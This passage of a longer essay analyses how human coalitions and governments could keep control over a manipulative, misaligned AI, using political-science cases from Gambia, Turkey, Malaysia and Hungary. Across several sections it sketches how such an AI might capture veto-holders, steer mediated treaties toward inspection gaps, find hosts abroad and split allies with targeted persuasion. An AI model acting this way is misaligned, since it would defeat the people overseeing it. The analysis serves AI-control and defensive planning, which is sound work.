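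Keeping a person in a post helps only if he can refuse. He needs information from somewhere other than the AI, time to think, a way to make his refusal take effect, and the ability to refuse without ruining his own life. An officer who approves 500 targets a day on a computer's advice is unlikely to notice the one he should reject.

Several people could each hold a veto over decisions as grave as approving a more powerful model. If an AI had a 20 percent chance of winning over each member of a five-person panel, and the members judged independently, it would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning over all five. It could reduce their independence by giving them all the same advice. Such a panel would also block some useful systems, so governments would probably accept it for only a few decisions.

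### Chips, power and maintenance

Even an AI with no human officials would need machines to run on, and for now people make, power and repair those machines. These workers' leverage depends on how quickly the AI would run out of what each group provides.

Cutting off electricity works fastest. A data centre without grid power typically has backup generators with fuel for a day or two, after which somebody has to deliver more. Withholding new chips would take much longer to have an effect. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be running after six and a half years. A ban on new chips could limit an AI's growth, but it wouldn't stop one that was already dangerous.

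Maintenance lies between the two. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. Running a finished model is less easily disrupted, since one faulty machine needn't stop the rest. If technicians walked out, the AI might therefore slow down over weeks or months, and it could use that time to look for replacements.

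All three kinds of leverage also require people in different countries to act together. If the AI had copies in twenty countries and nineteen cut the power, it could still run in the last one, and that country could demand a great deal in return for keeping the power on. Hospitals and water systems often share a grid with data centres, so cutting power to the whole grid would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Governments could prepare by giving large data centres separate connections that a person can disconnect by hand.

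At the stage of influence, an AI's dependence on human technicians is probably the strongest protection people have. It won't last by itself, because companies already have commercial reasons to want robots that can mine, build and repair without human help. An AI would only have to encourage them. Once robots could replace a failed chip and refuel a generator, a strike by the technicians would no longer threaten the AI.

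## Who could lead rivals, and what would keep them together?

Technicians in twenty countries could cut an AI's power on the same day only if somebody organised them. Their governments would want to know what the organiser planned to do afterwards with the authority to coordinate them. Opposition parties have a similar concern when they choose a joint candidate, because a candidate who wins may become the next ruler they have to fear.

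### Why rivals fear one another's victory

Gandhi (2008), in *Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections*, studied presidential elections in non-democratic states from 1946 to 2002. Opposition parties were less likely to unite when the presidency was powerful and they expected the ruler to accept defeat. A candidate can promise rivals ministries if they withdraw, but a president who can pick the cabinet, dissolve the legislature and declare an emergency can break that promise. In South Korea in the late 1980s, the opposition candidates Kim Dae Jung and Kim Young Sam each refused to withdraw. Together they won 54 percent of the vote, but the military regime's candidate became president with 36 percent.

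This seems to contradict Wahman, who found more coalitions where the ruler was weak. Both findings could be right. Parties won't bother to bargain over a hopeless race, but the closer they get to winning, the more it matters which of them wins.

Suppose the presidency is worth 100 to whoever holds it. A party leader who runs alone has a 15 percent chance of winning, so running is worth 15 to her. If she withdraws, her rival has a 60 percent chance of winning, and he promises her a ministry worth 30 if he does. There is only an even chance that he keeps his word, so withdrawing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9, and she runs. If the presidency were weaker and worth only 50, but the ministry were still worth 30, running would be worth 7.5 and she would withdraw.

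The parties can therefore limit the office's powers or find a candidate whose promises they believe. Laurel asked for the premiership and a share of the ministries because he did not want to rely on Aquino's goodwill alone.

### The Gambia's three-year president

Gambian parties tried both methods in 2016. Yahya Jammeh had ruled for 22 years when six opposition parties and an independent signed an agreement on 14 October. Two weeks later, 490 delegates met to choose a candidate. Three party leaders wanted the nomination, but 308 delegates voted for Adama Barrow, The Point reported. Barrow belonged to the United Democratic Party (UDP), whose much better-known leader, Ousainou Darboe, was in prison.

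*The 3 Years Transition Pledged and The 3 Years Jotna* (The Point, 2019), a petition that protesters later addressed to Barrow, sets out the terms. Barrow had to leave his party and run as an independent. If he won, he would lead a transitional government for three years and then hold an election in which he wouldn't stand. Halifa Sallah, who had lost the nomination, said the aim was to "eradicate incumbency", which he considered the first way of rigging elections. Leaders who lost the nomination could expect another chance in three years, without running against a sitting president.

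Barrow won in December with 43 percent to Jammeh's 40, although a third candidate had stayed outside the coalition. Jammeh accepted the result, then rejected it, and went into exile in January 2017 after West African troops entered the country.

Barrow had left the UDP as agreed, but he didn't leave office after three years. The constitution set a five-year term, and coalition members met him and agreed to extend his mandate. The coalition's chair, Fatoumatta Jallow-Tambajang, told the State House press corps that a memorandum of understanding couldn't make anyone head of state, The Point reported. Sallah replied that the constitution lets a president resign, so Barrow could legally have kept his word. Thousands protested in December 2019, and the government banned their movement the next month.

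Barrow served the full term and won again in 2021 with about 53 percent of the vote, according to allAfrica's *Gambia's Barrow Seeks Third Term Amid Cost-of-Living Crisis* (2026). He had also promised to limit presidents' terms. Parliament rejected the reforms in 2020 and 2025, and Barrow blames the opposition, according to ABC News' *President Adama Barrow secures controversial third term in Gambia's election* (2026). allAfrica's *Gambia's Adama Barrow Secures Third Term in Presidential Election* (2026) reports that he won a third term on 5 December 2026 with 39 percent, against 34 percent for Darboe and 13 percent for Talib Bensouda, a former mayor. Darboe and Bensouda together won more votes than Barrow, and all three men had once belonged to the UDP.

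The promise helped unite the parties before the election, but Barrow could break it afterwards with few consequences because he controlled the police and appointments, and his partners had only a signed document. They couldn't have written the three-year limit into the constitution without winning first. Even so, they were probably right to make the deal, because a president who stays too long but keeps holding competitive elections is a much smaller problem than Jammeh, whose rule was marked by killings and torture.

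### Turkey's late choice

In Turkey, six opposition parties met regularly for a year but put off choosing a candidate until about ten weeks before the 2023 election. On 2 March, five of the leaders agreed on Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, chair of the CHP, the alliance's largest party. The sixth, Meral Akşener of the Good Party, refused, according to bianet's *Türkiye's opposition alliance breaks up*. She called on Ekrem İmamoğlu or Mansur Yavaş, the mayors of Istanbul and Ankara, to stand instead, because both were well ahead of Erdoğan in the polls.

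Both mayors belonged to Kılıçdaroğlu's party and backed him within hours. Akşener came back on 6 March on condition that the mayors become vice-presidents if the alliance won, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akşener returns to 'Table of Six'*.

The leaders were also arguing about how to share power. According to Yetkin Report, Akşener objected to giving the heads of four much smaller parties the same authority as her. One of those leaders, Ahmet Davutoğlu, had promised that every decision would need a joint signature. According to Daily Sabah (2023), a pro-government newspaper, the alliance did plan to limit the winner, who would give up party membership once Turkey had returned to a parliamentary system.

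Kılıçdaroğlu was arguably a compromise leader, though mainly one who suited the other party leaders. Small parties could expect him to treat them generously, but that didn't make him the candidate most likely to win. He lost the run-off with just under 48 percent of the vote. İmamoğlu or Yavaş might have lost too, since their early lead in the polls could have disappeared during the campaign.

The Gambians agreed on how to choose a candidate before they knew who would win, so the losers had already accepted the vote. Akşener could change the decision only by threatening to leave, and she did so in public.

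### Would voters accept a rival's leader?

Party leaders who agree on a candidate still need their supporters to follow them. *Committed or Conditional Democrats?* (Gandhi and Ong, 2019) tested this in Malaysia, where one coalition had governed for decades and four opposition parties had formed an alliance to beat it. Two of the four disagreed sharply over the legal privileges of the Malay majority. The Democratic Action Party (DAP), a secular party that drew most of its support from ethnic Chinese and Indian voters, opposed them, while BERSATU, a new party, defended them.

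In a 2017 telephone survey, more than 90 percent of the alliance's supporters said they were likely to vote for it. The researchers then randomly divided respondents into three groups. They told one group only that the alliance might win, another that the DAP would also supply the next prime minister, and the third that BERSATU would. Then they asked again how likely people were to vote for the alliance.

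The prospect of a DAP prime minister cut support for the alliance by about 30 percentage points more among BERSATU supporters than among supporters of the alliance's other parties. DAP supporters showed no reliable change when they heard that BERSATU would lead. Gandhi and Ong think the two groups differed because BERSATU's supporters could return to the ruling party or vote for PAS, an Islamist party outside the alliance, while the DAP's supporters had no attractive alternative.

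The researchers acknowledge that ethnic prejudice may also have played a part. Only about 6 percent of the people they called took part, and each group had roughly a hundred BERSATU supporters, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, nearly everyone surveyed said it was important for the governing party to change from time to time, and many would apparently have given that up to keep an ally they didn't want out of power.

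The alliance's leaders seem to have understood the danger. In January 2018 they announced that BERSATU's leader, Mahathir Mohamad, would be prime minister, though the DAP had won far more seats at the previous election. The alliance won in May with a majority of one. Gandhi and Ong estimate that it would have lost 5 to 12 of the seats it gained if BERSATU voters had deserted at the rate found in the experiment.

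Mahathir had promised to hand over power to Anwar Ibrahim, another of the alliance's leaders. He resigned in February 2020 without doing so, as the government fell apart. According to 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Elvin Ong*, Malaysia had three prime ministers between 2018 and 2022 before Anwar took office.

### Who would hold AI power afterwards?

Gandhi and Ong studied voters, so applying their result to governments is speculative. The result suggests that a coalition against an AI would have to reassure the members with the best alternatives, even if others had contributed more. A government that could build its own advanced AI, or that had a good offer from the hostile one, could demand the most. The AI could make a coalition harder to lead just by improving its offer to one member.

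The prize would also be larger than a presidency, because after people stopped an AI, somebody would still control the chips it ran on, the best remaining systems and the right to build a successor. A company would have a similar worry, because if it shut down its own model, it could lose its customers to a competitor that had helped organise the shutdown.

The United States is the obvious candidate for a great power that could lead with its allies. It could act quickly, since it has many of the leading companies and much of the computing power. But it would be in Barrow's position, with far more power to keep. In the Agent-4 scenario, it offers close allies votes on a committee overseeing American AI, and more than a dozen other countries refuse its terms. The United States could make its promises more believable by handing over something it couldn't easily take back, such as chips in its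 partners' countries, but that would also give those partners more capacity to build a dangerous AI.

### A US–China arrangement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a way for two rivals to cooperate without either leading the other. It was published in July as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each inspects the other's data centres, and companies publish how they train their models. There is no global regulator, so each country keeps regulating its own companies.

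Progress is also reversible in the plan Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both could build them abroad, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The American ones could be in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since signing, and the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped.

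Barrow's partners had no comparable way to take back what he had gained with their help. However, a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, so the threat is believable only against a serious breach and would do little to stop a series of small ones.

Alexander (2026) writes in *Introducing Plan A* that other countries would join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He wrote parts of the plan but isn't listed as a co-author. The observers would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He calls including them a nice gesture, since no other country can do much with AI anyway. But they could still host a fugitive AI, as India and Brazil do in the Agent-4 scenario, and an AI looking for hosts would probably start with governments that had no real vote.

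The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan explains how each country could destroy the other's computers but hardly mentions how they would settle a dispute before that point. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban the technique. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until they agree. The essay argues that treaties exist to replace such contests with rules, and that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without such rules. But it would be hard to write rules that suited both, because a vote between two members can tie and neither would want a third country to break the tie.

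The essay also compares the kill switches with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a launch. But the evidence that an AI was taking over might be the opinions of experts who disagree. Each government could then suspect the other of planning to use the switches for an unrelated advantage. For instance, a government whose economy depended less on AI might gain from destroying both countries' data centres.

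China might not want the deal. The plan assumes that China fears losing the race, but the essay puts the American lead at only about eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, robots and many other industries. The project replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That helps only if the side that is behind knows it, since two governments that both expected to win would have little interest in a tie.

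The project's reply defends the loose rules as better than no agreement and invites critics to suggest something better. The project puts the chance that governments will cooperate on the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Semafor thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders.

### A body that nobody fears

Governments would probably fear a coalition led by the United Nations less than one led by Washington or Beijing. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A Secretary-General can bring governments together and embarrass them, but he can't compel them to act. The United States and China can each veto binding measures in the Security Council. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will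 have to pursue the framework for most of that year.

Governments may also compete to provide the neutral body. Semafor reported in July that China was speeding up its plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, which Washington probably wouldn't see as neutral.

A group of middle powers, such as those whose leaders signed the Finnish president's call for control of advanced AI, might seem more impartial. But like the UN, it would lack direct control of most of the relevant chips. Giving it that control would fix this weakness but also give others reason to fear the group, just as Barrow became more of a threat to his partners once he was president.

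It may be better for a weak, trusted body to call the meeting, set the date and keep the shared records, and for the governments that control the computers to switch them off. Neither could easily take over the other's job, although the powerful governments could still refuse to do theirs.

### The case against one coalition

A coalition strong enough to stop any AI could also exert great power over people. Under Plan A, governments could inspect nearly all the computers that run AI. According to the critical essay, the plan would reserve the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, for consumer services that reliably keep no record of what people ask. The equivalent of as many as 100 billion H100s could run without that protection. If businesses and politicians consulted AI about everything, a government that broke the privacy rules could read most of what mattered in its country.

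The project replies that the plan would still work with much more private computing. It also argues that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. The one exception it allows is a plan to halt advanced AI development for much longer. A reader responding to the essay is more pessimistic. He argues that for every plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that keeps it with the people in charge, and that they would always have reason to choose the plan that keeps them in power. Public pressure might stop them, but the countries with the least say would have the fewest ways to apply it.

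Unity can also make it harder to hear people who are right. In 2003 the United States led a coalition into Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction. France and Germany wanted to give inspectors more time, and some Americans treated this as a betrayal. The invaders found no stockpiles. Members of a coalition against a manipulative AI could dismiss a doubter especially easily by saying, sometimes correctly, that the AI had manipulated him.

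A false alarm might lead a coalition to shut down systems that hospitals needed, or to attack a country that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a single authority has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless system for a dangerous one. If five authorities judge independently with the same error rate, the chance that at least three make the mistake is about 1 percent. If all five rely on the same report, the chance is 10 percent again. This is a reason for governments to agree on a joint response but keep separate experts to judge whether it is necessary.

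### The AI offers to help

An AI that wanted to prevent united action could try to remove a coalition's leader, as human rulers already do. In November 2026 a Turkish court sentenced İmamoğlu, who was already in jail, to another two years and one month and banned him from politics, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*. The case concerned alleged irregularities in the vote that had chosen the CHP's new leader. An AI at the stage of influence couldn't jail anyone, but it could find a real scandal and reveal it during a crucial negotiation.

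A manipulative AI might gain more by becoming an adviser the coalition's leader can't do without than by disgracing him. The coalition can replace a disgraced leader, but it may spend years following one who is under the AI's influence.

The AI could also offer to lead, or at least to arbitrate. It belongs to no country or party, so rivals who couldn't accept each other's candidate might accept it. Research on AI mediation suggests why they would be tempted.

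In 2024 Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a study of a system they named the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their views on a divisive political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and chose a winner by a simulated vote. The group then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

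Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Groups became less divided after the discussion, and the revised statements took account of minority objections rather than just repeating the majority's view. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and none of the participants controlled an army or risked losing an industry.

Jinzhe Tan, Hannes Westermann and colleagues compared language models with people as mediators in 50 written disputes in *Robots in the Middle* (2024). Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated the models' messages as good as or better than the human ones in 84 percent of cases. Models have improved a lot since then, and they can talk to every party at any hour in its own language.

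But a mediator that can predict what each side will accept can also choose among acceptable agreements. Suppose five governments would sign any of ten possible treaties, one of which leaves a gap in the inspections. A hostile AI could recommend that treaty without lying, and every government would be satisfied. The AI would also have learned from the private talks what each government feared and how little it would settle for, which is what the AI would need to divide them later.

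People who worry about AI can also find an AI arbiter attractive. In Alexander's account, Plan A ends around 2040 with governments giving AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, because people break agreements and start wars. Governments do this only once they are very certain that the AIs share human aims. A misaligned AI would want them to do it sooner, and a coalition worn out by quarrels might agree.

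Governments could get much of the benefit at less risk by asking several separately built systems for drafts, publishing the drafts they rejected, and having their own negotiators talk without any AI present. This would be somewhat slower, and the systems might share the same faults.

### One leader or several?

A council is harder to capture than a single leader. If an AI has a 20 percent chance of winning over any one person, it has only about a 6 percent chance of controlling a majority vote among five people who decide independently. But it has a 67 percent chance of winning over at least one of the five, so it would probably have an informant on the council. Davutoğlu's joint signatures would make a council even slower, because one captured member could block any decision.

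An AI gains less from discrediting or bribing a leader whom the others can replace. If the coalition names successors in advance and changes its chair every six months, a scandal or a bribe gives the AI only a few months' advantage. The change has to be automatic, unlike in the Gambian agreement, which depended on Barrow choosing to step down. An AI could still wait for a chair who suited it, so the chair shouldn't be able to call off a shutdown alone.

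The members could agree that in an emergency any one of them may suspend a system on its own territory for a few days, but that a longer shutdown needs a majority. A false alarm would then do limited damage, and a captured chair couldn't block the initial suspension. The governments would still have to decide during those days whether to believe the member that raised the alarm.

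## Does it help to warn people that someone will try to divide them?

Members of an alliance can more easily believe an ally's alarm, or at least check it calmly, if they have already discussed who might want the alliance to fall apart. Warning them beforehand seems easy and sensible, but a warning works best against lies, and rulers have other ways to divide people.

### Dividing opponents by law

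A ruler can split his opponents by deciding which of them may compete. The political scientist Lust-Okar studied this in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for her book *Structuring Conflict in the Arab World* (2005). Where the ruler legalises some opposition groups and bans others, the legal ones have privileges to protect. Early in an economic crisis they may organise protests to press for reforms. If the crisis drags on, the banned groups grow stronger and may use the same protests to demand much more. The legal groups could then lose their privileges, either because the ruler punishes them or because the banned groups win. So they may stop organising protests just as the public gets angrier.

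Where a ruler treats all his opponents alike, none of them has privileges to protect, and they have more reason to join forces as a crisis deepens.

Besides using such rules, Morocco's palace deepened an old split between leftists and Islamists to prevent a broad opposition, according to SEPAD's *Leftist-Islamist cross-ideological opposition and cooperation in Morocco*. But in early 2011, during the Arab Spring, members of both camps joined the 240,000 to 300,000 Moroccans who occupied city squares to demand reform.

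Morocco's legal parties would have learned little from a warning, since they already knew that their position depended on the palace. An AI that governments depended on could create similar privileges by giving its best services to some governments and denying them to others. The favoured governments might want to restrict the AI while the excluded ones wanted to destroy it, and the favoured governments could then fear that the excluded ones would succeed.

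### Turkey's spliced video

Warnings seem more promising when an attempt to divide people relies on deception. On 7 May 2023, a week before Turkey's election, President Erdoğan showed a rally in Istanbul a video of his challenger, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, inviting people to vote. The video then showed Murat Karayılan, a founder of the PKK, the Kurdish militant group. Ünker and Sparrow (2023), in *Fact check*, traced the two halves to Kılıçdaroğlu's own advertisement and to much older PKK footage. Someone had spliced them together, apparently without AI.

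Kılıçdaroğlu needed the votes of both Turkish nationalists and Kurds, many of whom distrusted each other. The video made it look to the nationalists as if their candidate had terrorists on his side. If he had distanced himself from Kurdish politicians in response, he could have lost Kurdish votes instead.

Five days earlier, he had warned that his opponents would use online manipulation, according to Duvar English's *President Erdoğan displays montage video to link CHP and PKK*. But he warned of "dirty deeds" in general, which a politician can do before any election. Duvar English's *CHP ignored warnings about montage video during election campaign* reports that his party had also ignored warnings about the video itself.

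Exposing the montage did not end the argument. On 22 May Erdoğan told the state broadcaster that it "doesn't matter if it's a montage or not", because PKK members had supported the opposition with videos anyway. Duvar English's *Kılıçdaroğlu calls Erdoğan 'fabricator' over montage video linking former with PKK* reports Kılıçdaroğlu's response. Fact-checkers could show that the two clips didn't belong together, but this didn't reassure nationalists who already worried about what Kurdish voters would get in return for their support. Kılıçdaroğlu lost the run-off on 28 May, though nobody can say how many votes the video took from him.

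### Hungary's AI campaign

Fidesz used much newer technology in Hungary's 2026 campaign and lost. In one AI-made video, a little girl waits for her father to come home from a war, and then soldiers execute him. The message was that the challenger, Péter Magyar, would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. The party's central page and its Budapest branch posted the video, and the posts had 842,000 and 714,000 views, according to Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*. Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "programme" for Magyar's party, Tisza, which included a tax on pets. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) had already reported that Fidesz put AI-made footage into a video without saying so.

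These videos fooled many people. Political Capital surveyed 1,000 Hungarians by telephone in late March, as Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election*. Of those who had seen such videos, 37 percent said they had at some point mistaken a fake for a real video, and 52 percent said they had been unsure.

Some evidence suggests that the message behind the videos still failed. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. In another survey, 62 percent rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, although 78 percent of government supporters accepted it. The campaign seems to have kept loyal voters but persuaded few others.

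That doesn't tell us what effect the videos had. Fear might have fallen further without them. We also can't use the surveys to compare people who saw the fakes with people who didn't, because anyone who was completely fooled would not know they had seen one. This may partly explain why Tisza supporters reported the most exposure, at 88 percent. Krekó and colleagues suggest that the campaign disappointed Fidesz partly because 90 percent of Hungarians found such tactics entirely unacceptable, but people can still be fooled by tactics they disapprove of.

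Fidesz had other problems. The economy was poor, and Meta and Google had stopped carrying political advertisements in the autumn of 2025. Fidesz and its allies had accounted for 87 percent of the spending on those advertisements, so they lost much more advertising than Tisza did.

Campaigners have been less cautious. *Breaking the Spell*, a report from the pro-democracy network D-Hub, calls Orbán's use of AI a flop and praises Magyar for turning the propaganda into memes. Mockery can spread a reply further than a dry correction, but D-Hub had no measure of how many minds the memes changed. *Orbán's Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick*, an article by fact-checkers in Tech Policy Press, warns against judging propaganda by who won the election.

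### Taking the wedge away

Magyar also made some of the attacks less plausible. Orbán had long divided Hungarians into patriots and servants of foreign powers. *Péter Magyar Defeated Orbán on Nationalist Ground* (Enyedi, 2026) describes how Magyar put nearly all his messages in patriotic language and argued that a patriotic country was one where the trains ran and the hospitals worked.

Magyar used the same approach soon after the election, when the far-right party Our Homeland proposed that the new parliament sing the anthem of the Szeklers, an ethnic Hungarian community in Romania. The song has long divided Hungarians, and Magyar could have offended nationalists by refusing or liberals by agreeing. He agreed, and added the European anthem and a song widely known as the Roma anthem, which Roma children performed in parliament. This came too late to explain his victory, but it illustrates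 how a leader can accept one side's symbol without making the other side feel excluded.

Magyar's warnings were also more specific than Kılıçdaroğlu's. A former Fidesz insider, he used leaks and his knowledge of the party's methods to tell voters which smears to expect. One was an alleged sex video involving two prominent Tisza figures. Political Capital thinks the advance publicity may have persuaded parts of the pro-government media that the story was no longer worth pushing. This is plausible, but Political Capital inferred it from general psychological research and did not measure the effect of Magyar's warnings.

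People trying to resist an AI would find it hard to copy him. They would need someone who knew how the AI chose its targets, and that might have to be another AI.

### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

Fidesz's videos showed everyone the same thing. A chatbot is a more worrying persuader because it can answer objections, and researchers have tested this on a large scale.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, talk to nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Of eight strategies, supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Personalising the argument added only 0.43 points.

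Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but in the most persuasive conditions about 30 percent were inaccurate. A model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the models moved a candidate's opponents more than they moved existing supporters, and that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

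*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled people. The models beat championship debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The advantage disappeared when the models had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims a model made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

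The table shows how large the effects were and how long they lasted. The American, Canadian and Polish figures are differences in the share of people who intended to vote for a candidate, so they aren't directly comparable with changes on the agreement scale.

| | Participants | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average, 15.9 in the most persuasive conditions | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
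| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 in the US, plus people in Canada and Poland | 2–3 points in the US, 6–10 in Canada and Poland | About a third left after a month in the US |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | 12.9 points among people surveyed again later | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Even an effect of 1.9 points could matter, because someone trying to stop an alliance from acting may need to create doubt for only a few days. An AI could also talk to the same person every week, which these experiments did not test.

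The experiments also suggest that a general warning offers limited protection. The AI in the election experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Since everyone knew, the researchers couldn't tell whether people would have moved further without the warning. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had made things up, which suggests that telling people to watch out for lies would not help much.

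### Changing a view and breaking a friendship

These experiments were all about policies, candidates or a charity. None tested whether a model could make two allied groups stop trusting each other, which is a different problem in several ways.

An ally can respond to an accusation. If a chatbot tells a union that an environmental group has betrayed it, the union can call the group and ask. People also know their allies, whereas the participants in the 2026 experiments were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may have less of an advantage over someone the listener already trusts.

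On the other hand, an accusation against an ally can do damage even if the listener only half believes it. Personalisation added little in the experiments, but the models mostly had information about people's demographics, politics and reasons for their views. They had no access to two organisations' emails that showed what each resented about the other.

In 1970 the FBI set out to separate two camps in the Black Panther Party, one loyal to Huey Newton and the other to Eldridge Cleaver, who was in exile in Algeria. A US Senate committee led by Frank Church later reported that the FBI had sent Cleaver an anonymous letter saying that the party's leaders in California were undermining him. Cleaver assumed that a colleague had written it and expelled three of the party's representatives abroad. More letters followed, and the party split in 1971. The two camps also disagreed about armed struggle,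 so the letters weren't the only cause. But Cleaver's response to the first letter shows that a single private message can turn allies against each other.

Fake accounts can try the same thing in public. In 2022 Ellen Barry reported in the *New York Times* that 152 Russian accounts had posted about Linda Sarsour, a leader of the Women's March, a large American protest movement. Some posed as conservatives, and others as Black women who felt that white feminists ignored them. The movement's leaders did fall out, partly over accusations of antisemitism, but Barry found it very hard to say how much the accounts had contributed. In a 2020 study of 1,239 American Twitter users, Christopher Bail and colleagues found no evidence that contact with Russian accounts had substantially changed the users' political attitudes over a month.

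AI accounts may be harder to ignore. For several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and posed as, among other things, a trauma counsellor. According to a draft of the results, they succeeded three to six times as often as human users. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators objected to the deception. The draft is weak evidence about ordinary politics, since the users had asked people to persuade them. But the researchers said that nobody on the forum had said they suspected the comments came from an AI.

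### Practising on weakened examples

Psychologists have tried to make warnings more useful by adding practice, in a method called inoculation, after vaccination. They warn people about a manipulative technique, show them a weakened example, and explain how the technique works. Someone who has seen a clumsy attempt to blame one group for everything should be quicker to notice a subtler one.

In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested short cartoons about five manipulation techniques, including scapegoating and false choices between two options. In laboratory studies with more than 6,000 people, the cartoons helped viewers recognise the techniques and distinguish trustworthy posts from manipulative ones. The researchers then showed two of the cartoons as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, viewers answered a test question correctly about 5 percentage points more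 often than people who hadn't seen them. The gain is small, though cheap per viewer if millions of people watch. The question also tested recognition in a made-up example, and people who can recognise scapegoating there may still enjoy it when it targets a group they dislike.

The protection fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues tested a game called Bad News, in which players practise spreading misinformation. When the researchers retested players regularly, the benefit lasted for at least three months. Without these tests, it was no longer detectable after two months. In later experiments with more than 11,000 people, the protection from texts and videos lasted about a month, and reminders extended it. An alliance that expected a long struggle would therefore need regular drills.

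A more serious worry is that inoculation might make people distrust everything. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of games like Bad News and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The cartoons did better here, so the problem may depend on how people are taught.

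Training that makes an alliance's members more suspicious of all claims could be worse than no training. Suppose the members hear 100 claims about one another, of which 20 are false. Before the training, they reject 50 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. Afterwards, they reject 70 percent of the false claims and 30 percent of the true ones. They now reject four more false claims but also sixteen more true ones, perhaps including an ally's promise to act on the agreed day.

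A safer exercise would mix true and false messages and reward people for trusting the true ones. It could also teach members to check worrying claims, because an ally who rejects every accusation would miss a real betrayal.

### Divisions that an AI would find ready-made

Some of the divisions a misaligned AI would use already exist, so people can guess them in advance. The table lists four. The example messages in it are invented, but each contains some truth.

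| Division | What an AI could tell one side | The real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | They'll keep a hidden system after you switch yours off | A country that stops alone may lose its lead |
| People worried about present harms and people worried about future ones | Their far-fetched fears take attention from people suffering now | Regulators and donors have limited time and money |
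| Workers and owners | They want to protect their profits, not you | Automation can raise profits while cutting wages |
| People attached to AI systems and people who fear them | They want to destroy someone you love | A shutdown would end a relationship that matters to the user |

The last division has already affected a company's decisions. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in its chatbot with a newer model. Some users had become attached to the old one, and after many complaints the company restored it for paying customers within days. People like these might sincerely defend a dangerous system, and opponents who called them dupes would make it easier for the AI to keep their loyalty.

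Warning an American official that an AI will stir up fear of China doesn't make it safe to trust China. A warehouse worker who learns that an AI is spreading anger at employers may still lose his job to a robot. If someone exposed the AI as the source, the worker could reasonably answer, as Erdoğan did about his video, that the underlying claim was true.

Some of the disagreements are narrower than they look. People who worry about biased hiring software and people who worry about an AI takeover could both support independent testing and compulsory reports of serious incidents without agreeing on which danger is greater. An AI would find it harder to divide the two groups if they had already won something together.

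### Messages that nobody else sees

A public attempt to divide people gives its targets a chance to respond. Magyar could mock the Fidesz videos because everyone knew about them, and Kılıçdaroğlu's supporters could find the advertisement that his half of the video came from. Even messages in private groups can leak. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that analysts had found private Facebook groups spreading party messages in the Hungarian campaign.

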